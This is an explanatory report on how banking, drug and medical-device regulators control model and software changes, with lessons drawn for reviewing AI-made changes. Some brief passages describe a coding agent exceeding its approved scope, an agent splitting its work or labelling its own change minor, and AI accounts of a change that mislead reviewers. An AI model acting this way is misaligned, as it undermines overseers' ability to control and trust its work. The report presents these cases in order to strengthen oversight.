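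The people who use a model can raise useful objections, but they rarely challenge a result that benefits them. The bank's car-loan sales team would probably complain if the new version rejected more applicants and keep quiet if it accepted more. The regulators therefore wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

They were similarly cautious about developers, whom they considered an important but not objective source of information about a model, and never the only one. The same caution would apply to an AI system's account of its own change, and a reviewer who only reads that account and finds it convincing has not yet challenged the change.

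### Testing the old version against the new one

The 2011 text also describes a test called parallel outcomes analysis. The bank makes forecasts with both the original and adjusted models, and later compares both sets with what actually happened. If the adjusted model doesn't do better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original.

Suppose the bank keeps using the old version of its car-loan model to make decisions, and has the new version score the same 10,000 borrowers in the background. A year later, the invented results look like this:

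| Borrowers | Number | Old version's forecast of defaults | New version's forecast of defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 6,000 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Self-employed | 3,000 | 125 | 210 | 150 |
| Retired | 1,000 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 250 | 300 | 300 |

The new version forecasts the total correctly, while the old one is 50 defaults short. If the bank had checked only the total, it would have switched. But the new version's total is right only because two errors cancel out: it forecasts 60 too few defaults among salaried borrowers and 60 too many among the self-employed. It treats irregular income as a warning sign, although irregular income is normal for the self-employed. The errors in each group add up to 50 for the old version (20 + 25 + 5) and 120 for the new one (60 + 60 + 0).

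The bank also has to ask whether chance could explain misses of this size. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults among the salaried would typically vary by about 11, the square root of 6,000 × 0.02 × 0.98. Chance could then explain the old version's miss of 20, but not a miss of 60. In practice, a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the bank should allow for somewhat more variation.

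With the new version, the bank would turn away self-employed people who would have repaid, and lend too cheaply to salaried ones. The regulators warned that every test has weaknesses, and wanted banks to use several.

Parallel outcomes analysis is attractive for AI-made changes because the reviewer doesn't need to know the author's reasoning. It works equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the new version, and a fluent explanation can't improve the result.

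However, the full test takes time, and a bank that receives several proposed versions a week can't wait a year for each. For models with long forecasts, the regulators suggested adding "early warning" measures soon after introduction, though not as a substitute for the full test. For a car loan, the bank could count missed payments in the first three months. It could also run both versions on past loans that the developer didn't use to build either one.

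A second limitation is that the bank sees repayment only for people who got a loan, so if the new version would accept applicants whom the old one rejected, the bank can't tell whether they would have repaid.

The advice on models bought from outside vendors may also help with AI-made changes. A bank often can't see a vendor's code, so the regulators suggested relying more on benchmarking, which compares the model with another one, and on sensitivity analysis, which checks whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the result. They also wanted banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the vendor disappeared. A bank that accepts a model written by AI has the code, but its staff may not understand it much better than they would a vendor's product.

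### What the 2026 text kept and dropped

SR 26-2 came with much less detail. The main differences for a bank that changes a model are these:

| Matter | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Clear statement at the start | Kept |
| Evidence for choices | Documented evidence for all choices | Validators assess and document key choices |
| Alternatives | A fundamental part of modelling | One possible form of testing |
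| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing |
| Effect on other models | Developers evaluate models that use the results | Banks consider dependencies when they assess overall risk |
| Material changes | Validation before implementation | No separate provision |
| Old version against new | Parallel outcomes analysis | Not mentioned |
| Code changes | Restricted, logged and auditable | Not mentioned |
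| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Documentation | Clear to someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |

For change control, the most important difference is that the guidance now covers model changes in less detail. The Federal Reserve says that when a bank should validate a model depends partly on how often and how extensively the bank changes it. A bank could reasonably conclude that it should validate a large change before using it, but the Federal Reserve no longer tells it to.

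The agencies still ask for a justification in one case, when a bank customises a model it bought from a vendor. Sound practice then includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments. The agencies give no matching advice for a model the bank built itself, so the bank in the example would have clearer advice on recording the new input if it had bought its car-loan model.

The standard for documentation has also become vague. In 2011 the regulators said that managing model risk without adequate documentation would be ineffective. Now they say that adequate documentation "helps", for example by keeping operations running and tracking recommendations. They no longer describe the reader it should satisfy, which was the most useful part of the standard for anyone who has to approve work they didn't write.

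The end of the annual review is a smaller loss than it may seem, because the old text let banks meet the requirement by confirming at least once a year that each model's earlier validation was still good enough. Some banks evidently did more. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, reports industry complaints that the old guidance was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

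Orrick also reads the 2026 text as placing less weight on independent validation, because the agencies say that quality depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. The text does drop the advice on reviewers' pay and on their explicit authority to challenge developers. But the 2011 guidance also said that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by results. The 2026 text keeps the principle of independence, making "sufficient independence" one of the three conditions of effective challenge and still giving badly aligned incentives as an example of a conflict of interest.

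The guidance is now aimed at fewer banks. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter applied to every bank it supervised, with allowance for size. In 2017 the FDIC generally left out banks with under $1 billion in assets. The 2026 text uses a much higher threshold of $30 billion, although it may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

The agencies' statement that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism affects all of them. Its footnote cites existing regulations of all three agencies, which suggests that they were applying a general policy on guidance rather than making a concession about models. An examiner who finds that a bank rewrote its loan model without keeping a record can no longer object simply because the record is missing, but would have to connect it to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. Some binding duties may still help because, according to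 the 2011 letter, the capital rules for certain banks contained their own validation requirements. The OCC did not include those rules among the documents it withdrew in April.

### Generative and agentic AI

In the footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, the agencies also say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide" its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the document doesn't cover.

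The sentence also applies to simple spreadsheet calculations and rule-based software, which the new definition of a model leaves out. So if a coding agent rewrites a loan model and a savings-interest program, the guidance covers only the change to the loan model. Either change could harm thousands of customers, so a bank that wants consistent records will have to write a policy that covers both.

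The agencies promised in April to request information on AI, but the request doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the regulatory background up to that point and doesn't mention one. Five federal agencies had already asked in March 2021 about banks' use of AI and their controls over it, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021). The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, including their response to AI threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

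Supporters of the April change think the old guidance, SR 11-7, had become a burden. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association, a trade body, welcomed the new text as making room for responsible innovation. The piece partly agrees, arguing that SR 11-7 was designed for conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to large language models was slowing their careful use.

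The author objects that the regulators removed the framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with an owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and a mistake can spread before anyone notices which agent made it. The author also expects examiners to keep asking banks how they monitor, test and challenge these systems, whatever the guidance leaves out.

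Other writers disagree more about how much the gap matters than about what banks should do. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still have to deal with the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thought examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

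*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times in October 2026, describes the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC as still questioning banks, now about AI agents. According to two unnamed sources, the regulators wanted to know what limits banks set, how they monitor and approve an agent's actions, and whether they can track and audit its decisions. Banks were expected to answer largely the same questions about code under SR 11-7.

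On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of a failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent with permission to make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

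The framework creates no new duties, and according to Steptoe the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It does return to the subject of change, however. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), after a material change a bank may document what a system is for, what data it can use, what actions it can take and when a person should step in. Steptoe adds that validating a system once may not be enough if a vendor's update or a reworded prompt can change its behaviour.

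The framework's most useful idea for AI-made changes may be how it treats an agent that does more than the bank approved. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state an agent's limits in testable terms and treat any activity outside them as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. Suppose the bank asks a coding agent to replace one input in the car-loan model, and the agent also corrects a rounding error in the interest calculation program. The correction may be right, but nobody proposed it, looked for its effects or tested it. The bank could record a control failure and then decide, as a separate change, whether to keep the correction.

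## How do these industries decide which changes need the most scrutiny?

All three industries use triage, sorting changes by risk so that review effort matches what could go wrong. A triage rule uses a few facts about a change to determine what evidence the change needs and who must approve it. A drug factory does this internally when it classes a change as critical, major or minor. Regulators also have rules about which changes they want to see and when, and each regulator bases its rules on different facts.

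### Drugs: the potential for harm

A company that sells an approved drug in the United States must tell the FDA about each change to the conditions in its approval, unless the approval already allows for it. Under the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the category depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency:

- If the potential is substantial, the FDA must approve the change before the company sells any medicine made with it.
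- If the potential is moderate, the company notifies the FDA and may start selling 30 days after the agency receives the notice.
- For some moderate changes, such as adding a test, the company may start selling as soon as the FDA receives the notice.
- If the potential is minimal, the company describes the change in its next annual report.

In every category, the company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it sells the product. Even the annual report must contain a full description of the change and the data from any tests. The category therefore mostly determines when the FDA sees the evidence and whether the company must wait for an answer.

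Companies can also get a type of change moved to a lower category by having the FDA approve a test protocol for it in advance. The FDA sometimes reclassifies changes itself. In 2014, it added more changes to the annual report list after the number of manufacturing supplements (the first three kinds of filing) had risen for several years, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014).

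### Device software: four questions

A 510(k) is the usual submission a device maker sends the FDA before selling a device, to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. The FDA's 2011 draft on when a change needs a new 510(k) caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, according to the National Law Review.

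The current advice is the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which the FDA still listed as final in June 2026. It is not binding, and the agency wrote it under the old quality rules, but the legal test for a new 510(k) is separate from those rules. The maker works through these questions in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the maker documents the change and probably needs no new 510(k).
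2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, the answer is the same.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does preventing such harm require a new or altered safeguard? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k), and if not, it documents why.

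The second question, whether a change only returns the device to its specification, can be hard to answer. The FDA gives two examples of laboratory analysers that wrongly merged new records with old ones. In the first, the programmers had made a coding error, so correcting it returned the device to its specification and the maker could simply document the fix. In the second, the programmers had followed an incorrectly worded software requirement, so the maker had to change the specification and go on to the third question. The two faults would look much the same to a user. If a coding agent reports only that it fixed a record-merging bug, the reviewer can't tell which kind of fix it made.

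Risk normally combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. But a software fault is a systematic error that will recur whenever the same conditions do, and the FDA says traditional statistics can't give its probability. If the maker can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. This approach would suit AI-made changes too, because the reviewer could classify a change by its worst plausible result without trusting the AI's view that a fault is unlikely.

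Test results can increase the scrutiny a change to a medical device receives, but they can't reduce it. If the tests produce unexpected results, the maker must reconsider its decision not to file a new 510(k). If its risk assessment found that the change could significantly affect safety, it must file one even if the device passes every test.

The number of lines changed is also a poor guide. Putting a new company logo on every screen may change many parts of the program without requiring a submission. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may require one even if the maker claims the same performance and risks as before, because the rewrite could affect performance indirectly. Coding agents make such rewrites easy, so a triage rule for AI-made changes should probably require evidence that the new code behaves the same as the old.

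### Banks: materiality

The US banking guidance sorts models by importance but has no categories for changes. According to the Federal Reserve, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Models used for purposes such as meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk generally count as riskier. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material.

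If a bank gave each change the tier of the model it affects, a corrected label and a new main input in the car-loan model would get the same review.

The EU has more precise rules for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. The calculation uses risk-weighted exposure, which is roughly the amount lent, adjusted for the risk of the loans. If a model change lowers this figure, the bank can hold less capital.

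*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission for any model change on a list of material changes. The bank also needs permission if a change lowers risk-weighted exposure by at least 1.5% across the whole banking group, or by at least 15% across the loans that the model covers. It must give two months' notice of other changes that lower risk-weighted exposure across those loans by at least 5% or are on a second list. It reports all remaining changes afterwards, at least once a year. If it is unsure which category applies, it must choose the highest.

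Only decreases count towards these percentages, because the aim is to stop banks from understating their risk. Suppose a new version of the car-loan model wrongly doubles the estimated risk of self-employed borrowers. The bank's risk-weighted exposure would rise, so the change would not cross any threshold, though it might still fall under one of the lists. The percentages measure danger to the bank and its depositors, and a business that copied them would have to add its own measure of harm to customers.

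The 2014 regulation was still in force in July 2026, but market-risk models have had their own regulation since November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025). The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, has proposed changes to the 2014 text in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). The draft keeps the percentages but shortens the list of changes that need permission whatever their size, because supervisors had so many material changes to review that banks were waiting too long to use improved models.

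The EBA also considered dropping the list and relying on the percentages alone. It estimated that this would have removed about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years, and called such a reduction unwarranted. Most of the changes that supervisors examined had therefore qualified because of their type and would have fallen below the percentage thresholds. One reason is that a fundamental change may show its effect on capital only at a different stage of the business cycle. The estimate comes from a period when many banks were repairing their models, so the share may be different in future.

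Lowering the thresholds would not have solved the problem either. The EBA expected lower thresholds to catch mostly changes that didn't need a supervisor's attention.

### Five changes under three schemes

The table sorts five kinds of change under the US drug rule, the FDA's software guidance and the EBA's draft. The bank entries apply only to changes below the percentage thresholds.

| Kind of change | Drug | Device software | EU credit model | Reason |
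|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to what the regulator approved | New mixer of the same design: annual report | Fix for barcodes that the program cut short, against its specification: document | Latest year of data added: report afterwards | The approved description still applies |
| Adds a check | Extra test in the specification: notify, then sell | Second safeguard where the first already works: document | Extra validation test: report afterwards | A bad result is less likely to get through |
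| Loosens a check | Wider limit in the specification: FDA approval | Surgical robot may move further before a fault stops it: new 510(k) | Test of the model's predictions removed: two months' notice | A bad result is more likely to get through |
| Replaces one part | Different inactive ingredient: FDA approval | New measurement on a brain monitor: new 510(k) | One input replaced: two months' notice | The new part may bring new errors |
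| Replaces the core method | Step removed from sterile processing: FDA approval | Alarm algorithm rewritten: possibly a new 510(k) | Simple regression replaced by a neural network: permission | Old evidence may no longer apply |

The schemes largely agree on which changes need little attention. They differ more on replacing a single part. The EBA's draft would require only notice unless the new input fundamentally changed how the model ranks or groups borrowers, and the bank would define "fundamentally". A US bank following SR 26-2 would have to choose its own category for each of the five changes.

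All three schemes make it easy to add a check, which is sensible because a company that had to wait for permission might put off a safety improvement. But if a device maker adds a safeguard because the cleared device didn't control a serious hazard, the maker probably needs a new 510(k), since the safeguard itself might not work.

### Who chooses the category, and who checks it

In all of these schemes, the company that wants the change also classifies it. A lower category usually means a faster release, so the company has a reason to choose one. Even an honest company can only consider the effects it has noticed. The ventilator manufacturer, for instance, saw its heavier valve disc as a minor change. A company therefore has to do some searching for side effects before it classifies a change. If it uses the category to decide whether to search, it may never find the effects that would have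 put the change in a higher category.

Regulators check the middle categories better than the lowest one, where misclassified changes tend to end up. When a drug company gives 30 days' notice of a change, the FDA can reply that the change needs approval first, and the company must then hold the product back. If the FDA later disapproves the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the medicine. But if the company puts a serious change in its annual report, the FDA may not learn of it until months after patients have started taking the new version. If a device maker decides that a change doesn't need a new 510(k), it keeps its reasoning in its own files, where the FDA might read it during an inspection.

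The EBA's draft requires an independent person inside the bank to review the category of every change, including those the bank reports only afterwards. The bank must also explain why it is making the change, and in particular whether the change corrects a known deficiency. This would be worth copying for AI-made changes. If an AI system writes a change and also labels it minor, the reviewer should check the label before using it to decide how closely to read the change.

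There seems to be little published evidence on how often companies choose the wrong category. The EBA's 70% figure measures how much two sorting rules disagree, not how often banks misapply either one. A company could estimate its own error rate by having reviewers reclassify a random sample of its minor changes without seeing the original label.

### Splitting a change

The 2014 regulation forbids banks to split one material change into several smaller ones. It has to, because thresholds make splitting attractive.

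Suppose a bank's vehicle-loan model covers loans with a risk-weighted exposure of €1,000 million. The bank develops a new way to estimate how much money it recovers from repossessed vehicles. It applies the method first to cars, then to vans, motorbikes and caravans, and each step lowers the exposure by €40 million. The first step is a 4% drop and the last is about 4.5%, because the exposure has by then fallen to €880 million. Judged by size alone, the bank could report each step after making it, but together the steps lower the exposure by 16%, and a change of that size requires permission.

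Under the EBA's draft, these four steps would count as one change because they are of the same nature. Different modifications that a bank makes at the same time would also count as one. But if a change takes more than a year to introduce and splitting it makes the work more effective and efficient, the bank may send its supervisor a phased plan and measure each part separately. The four steps could then each fall below the thresholds again, although the supervisor would know about the plan.

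The draft is also lenient about a change that affects several models, because the bank must measure the effect on each model separately. If a new definition of default lowered the group's total exposure by 1% through each of three models, the total would fall by 3%, but no single model's effect would reach the 1.5% threshold. The EBA preferred this approach partly because it reduces the burden on banks.

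The FDA wants device makers to assess simultaneous software changes both separately and together, and it notes that a single changed line of code may not count as a change in its own right. This matters for coding agents, which may split one task into many small edits. Reviewers should classify the task as a whole, or its category will depend on how the agent splits it.

### Small changes that add up

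Small changes can also add up to a large one that nobody intended. To catch this, the FDA says device makers should compare each changed version with the one in the device's most recently cleared 510(k), rather than with the previous version.

For example, suppose the FDA cleared a patient monitor that sounds an alarm within 10 seconds of a dangerous heart rhythm. The maker then issues five software updates, each of which adds one second to the delay. Each update looks trivial compared with the version before it, but after the fifth, the alarm can take 15 seconds, 50% longer than on the cleared device, and a doctor might well consider that significant.

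The US drug rule has no equivalent instruction, though companies must list all the changes in each annual report together. The FDA's guidance, *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA*, also has a section on multiple related changes. The EU bank thresholds compare the figures just before and just after each change, so unrelated changes made at different times could add up to a large drop in capital without any of them needing permission.

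The FDA also gets a later chance to review changes made without a new 510(k). When a maker next files one, it should describe the other changes it has made since the last clearance, if they are of a kind that the original submission would have covered. A reviewer can then see the five small delays on one list.

Teams that accept AI-made changes could borrow both ideas. They would keep a copy of the last version that a person reviewed in full, and compare each new version with both that copy and the previous version. Once the accumulated differences were large enough to have needed a full review as a single change, they would carry out that review, even if every step had been minor.

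## How is a change tied to the tests that support it?

Once a company has decided how much scrutiny a change needs, it has to work out which tests to run again. Device makers do this with a traceability matrix, which lists requirements, design elements and tests. Many versions also list the user need behind each requirement, the hazard it guards against and the latest test result.

According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a traceability matrix should work in both directions. A reader can trace forwards from a requirement to see whether anyone has built and tested something to meet it, and backwards from a piece of the design to see whether anyone asked for it. Tracing backwards would help a reviewer spot a feature that a coding agent added without being asked.

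### A matrix for a pump alarm

An infusion pump pushes medicine through a tube into a patient's vein. If the patient lies on the tube and blocks it, the pump keeps pushing, the pressure rises and the tube stretches. The pump sounds an alarm when the pressure reaches a threshold.

Suppose a pump has a threshold of 60 kilopascals (kPa, a unit of pressure), and its tubing takes in an extra 0.01 ml of medicine for each kPa. When the alarm sounds, the tube holds 0.6 ml that should have reached the patient. At a flow rate of 10 ml an hour, the alarm takes 3.6 minutes:

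Time to alarm = threshold × stretch ÷ flow rate = 60 × 0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.06 hours

Part of the pump's matrix might look like this:

| Row | User need | Hazard | Requirement | Design element | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nurse learns of a blockage quickly | Patient goes without medicine | Alarm within 5 minutes at 10 ml an hour | Pressure threshold | Block the tube and time the alarm | 3.6 minutes: pass |
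| False alarms | Nurse can trust the alarm | Nurses start to ignore it | No alarm at 50 kPa | Pressure threshold | Hold the pressure at 50 kPa | Silent: pass |
| Surge | Patient gets no sudden extra dose | Overdose when the nurse clears the tube | Release of 0.7 ml at most | Tubing | Clear the tube after an alarm and measure the release | 0.6 ml: pass |
| Loudness | Nurse hears the alarm from the corridor | Nobody comes | At least 65 decibels at 3 metres | Loudspeaker | Measure the sound | 70 decibels: pass |

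Nurses then complain that the alarm goes off when patients bend their elbows, which can raise the pressure to 70 kPa. The maker proposes a threshold of 80 kPa and a new requirement that the pump stay silent at 70 kPa.

An engineer looks for "pressure threshold" in the design column and finds the rows for speed and false alarms. The engineer must reopen both, because their results came from a pump with the old threshold. With the new threshold, the alarm sounds after 4.8 minutes and stays silent at 70 kPa, so both tests pass. The loudness row can stay closed because the loudspeaker hasn't changed.

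The surge row should have been reopened too. With the higher threshold, 0.8 ml builds up behind the blockage, which is over the limit. But the row lists only the tubing, so the engineer's search misses it and the matrix still shows 0.6 ml and a pass. If the row had also been linked to the threshold, the engineer would have repeated the test and seen it fail. The maker could then have tried stiffer tubing, or made the pump run backwards briefly before the nurse clears the tube.

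Software can help with existing links. *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), a report on a seminar of researchers and engineers, describes tools that mark a link as "suspect" when someone modifies the item at either end. A person then has to check the link. In the pump's matrix, such a tool would mark the links to the threshold but nothing in the surge row, which has no links.

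A count of tested requirements wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the pump has a test for every requirement and its coverage looks complete. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), by researchers who worked with a large telecommunications company, distinguishes links between requirements and tests, which measure coverage, from links between code and tests, which show the impact of a change.

Sindavalam, writing in the trade magazine *24x7*, attributes recent recalls and corrections of infusion systems and other devices to weak traceability and change control. In many cases, he writes, software updates introduced new errors because makers had not fully traced requirements to the code or its tests.

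### Who asks for these links

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires links among requirements, implementation, tests and risk controls. The FDA's guidance on software submissions, which is not binding, also leads its reviewers to look for documents that tie requirements to test results. The security firm Blue Goat Cyber says the same of the cybersecurity guidance that the FDA issued on 3 February 2026. The firm warns makers against building the traceability matrix, the table that records these links, just before they submit, because they then have to interview engineers again and reread old design documents to find out which control addressed which threat.

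*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) lists similar guidelines for cars, trains, aircraft and spacecraft. The aviation guideline DO-178B bases the required links on risk, as triage does. Depending on how critical a requirement is, the maker may have to trace it through the design and source code to the program that the aircraft's computer runs.

### Do links help the people who use them?

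The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015), in which 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks for two programs that other teams had developed. Participants had trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect their problem-solving rather than their programming skill.

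With links, participants were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The second figure is relative, so if people solved four tasks in ten without links, they would solve six in ten with them. This is a large effect, but the experiment did not measure the work of making the links, and no one had to run the solutions.

*The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Architecture-Level Software Understanding* (Javed and Zdun, 2014) reports two more experiments, on how well people understand a program's overall structure. Participants with trace links gave significantly more correct answers.

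Evidence from working projects is weaker. *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a follow-up study by Mäder and Patrick Rempel of medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component of a program, they measured how far the existing links supported a particular development activity, and compared this with the number of defects. The summary reports a significant effect on the defect rate but doesn't give its size. Nobody assigned the links at random, so careful teams may have both kept better links and written better code.

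Like the participants in Mäder and Egyed's experiment, people who review AI-made changes are working on a program they didn't write. But the participants had to work out a change themselves, while a reviewer has to judge one that looks finished. Links probably help with that too, though these experiments didn't test it.

### What device makers sent to the FDA

*Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the trace links in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA. It found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety promptly. Paul Jones, one of the researchers, spent 25 years at the FDA. In an interview with Ketryx, the software company he later joined, he said traceability was essential to his confidence in a submission's claims.

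Cleland-Huang and colleagues found that all ten submissions made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, others were redundant, and some joined items at the wrong level of detail. For example, a link from one alarm requirement to a 200-page design document would be too broad to be useful. These problems made it very difficult to understand why individual links existed. A later analysis of seven projects in the car, aviation, medical and space industries found similar problems.

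Ten submissions is a small sample, and device makers may do better now, but the explanations for the poor results aren't specific to that period. Engineers told the researchers that they often add links at the end, mainly to comply with the rules. Jane Cleland-Huang also blames the certifying bodies, which she says ask for links between almost every pair of document types without clearly explaining their purpose, then tend to accept only some of them. Rempel adds that links become outdated as the software changes, so a matrix that was accurate at approval may be wrong two years later.

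Cleland-Huang suggests concentrating on the links between hazards, claims about safety and the evidence for those claims. She also favours recording links as part of the work, for example by having developers tag each request with the code they wrote for it. A coding agent could easily do this for every change, however tedious, but someone would still have to check a sample of its tags.

### Can language models supply missing links?

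AI-written code usually lacks explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it, according to *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore tried using language models to recover the links afterwards.

*TraceLLM* (2026) divides traceability work into adding missing links between existing items, linking new items to an established set, and creating links from scratch. When an agent changes its software, a company with an up-to-date traceability matrix would mostly need to link new items, while a company without one would have to create the links from scratch.

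A tool called TVR reached 98.87% accuracy when it checked links between two levels of requirements for car systems, according to *ReqToCode* (2026). But both levels are written in ordinary language, and the tool was judging links that someone had proposed. Finding links between requirements and code is much harder.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this with an August 2025 version of GPT-5 on three Java programs, for tourism, healthcare and drones, and compared the model's links with a list of known correct ones. The older method finds the 20 files most similar to a requirement and shows the model only those, while the newer methods give it all the code.

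| Method | Share of real links found | Share of proposed links that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, cautious prompt | 42.3% | 43.6% |
| All code, cautious prompt | 50.4% | 43.5% |
| All code, prompt to include doubtful links | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| All code, debate between copies of the model | 71.0% | 24.5% |

In the debate, one copy of the model argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides after the two have answered each other. This removes many wrong links but also some right ones.

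Overall accuracy would be misleading here. The healthcare program has 29,606 possible pairs of a requirement and a file, and only 286 of them are real links, so a tool that always answered "no link" would be 99% accurate without finding any real links.

On the same program, the prompt that asked for doubtful links to be included produced 2,119 proposals, of which 245 were right, and missed 41 real links. That is about 16 files per requirement, about two of them right. At a minute each, a reviewer could check the proposals in about 35 hours, compared with nearly 500 hours for every possible pair. A company would still need another way to find the missing links.

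The model tended to miss files that contained little text related to the requirement. In the tourism program, one requirement describes how a tourist leaves feedback about a site. With the cautious prompt, the model missed a file that helps to meet this requirement but contains no reference to feedback, visits, ratings or comments. It also missed a file in which only 30 of 281 lines were relevant. Wrong comments can mislead a model too, and this program had been translated from Italian with mistakes. According to one comment, a search returned an empty result when it found a match, the reverse of what it did.

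The missing link in the pump's matrix could be hard to find for the same reason. The code that sets the alarm threshold would probably contain terms for pressure and alarms but none for a dose released later. A model might still infer the connection from physics, and newer models may be better at this than GPT-5. The researchers evaluated links to code, so their figures don't measure how well a model would match requirements or code to tests.

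Another approach is to learn from a company's own past changes. Cleland-Huang and colleagues include Markus Borg's account of a tool that did this at an automation company, using 12 years of problem reports. For each new report, it suggested documents and other items outside the code that the fix might affect. Developers found the tool useful, but its first ten suggestions contained only about 40% of what the fixes affected.

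### A correct link to the wrong test

Even a correct link shows only that a test exists. The pump's speed requirement is linked to a test that runs at 10 ml an hour and passes with both the old threshold and the new one. A newborn baby might receive medicine at 1 ml an hour. At that rate, the alarm would take 36 minutes to sound with the old threshold and 48 with the new one. A reviewer can't see this danger in the matrix, because the requirement and the test use the same rate. The reviewer would need to know how hospitals use the pump to think of checking the rate for newborns.

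An AI system that writes both the code and the tests could make such gaps more common. If it misunderstands a requirement, it may make the same mistake in both the code and the test, and the test will still be correctly linked.

Links don't show that the stated reason for a change is true either. The maker said it raised the threshold because patients were setting off the alarm by bending their elbows. The repeated test shows that the new pump stays silent at 70 kPa, which would be true whatever had caused the alarms. If most of them came from a clamp that sometimes pinched the tube, the new pump would still pass the test, but the clamp would go on blocking the medicine and nurses would find out later than before. To check the reason, a reviewer would need the nurses' complaints and the pressure logs from the pumps involved, so the record of the change should link to those as well.

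## What does a named person's signature add?

A signature on the record of a change can give the signer a reason to check the work, come with the power to refuse the change, and tell investigators whom to ask after a failure. A company can easily get one of these without the others. If a factory has a junior clerk sign every form, investigators will know whom to ask, but the clerk may not know what to check and probably can't refuse.

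The Qualified Person (QP) role best combines all three. A QP is the named individual who must certify each batch of medicine in the EU before release. Banks have looser versions of this role.

### The Qualified Person

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to have at least one QP permanently available before it can get permission to make medicines. The QP normally needs a four-year university education in a field such as pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, from analytical chemistry to toxicology. The QP also needs practical experience, usually at least two years, of analysing and testing medicines for an authorised manufacturer.

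For each batch, the QP must certify in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. Inspectors must be able to consult the register for at least five years.

A new directive will repeal the 2001 directive, according to *EU Pharma Package*, a trade news item. RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) gives the date of entry into force as 23 December 2026. EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition until 2028, during which member states update their national laws.

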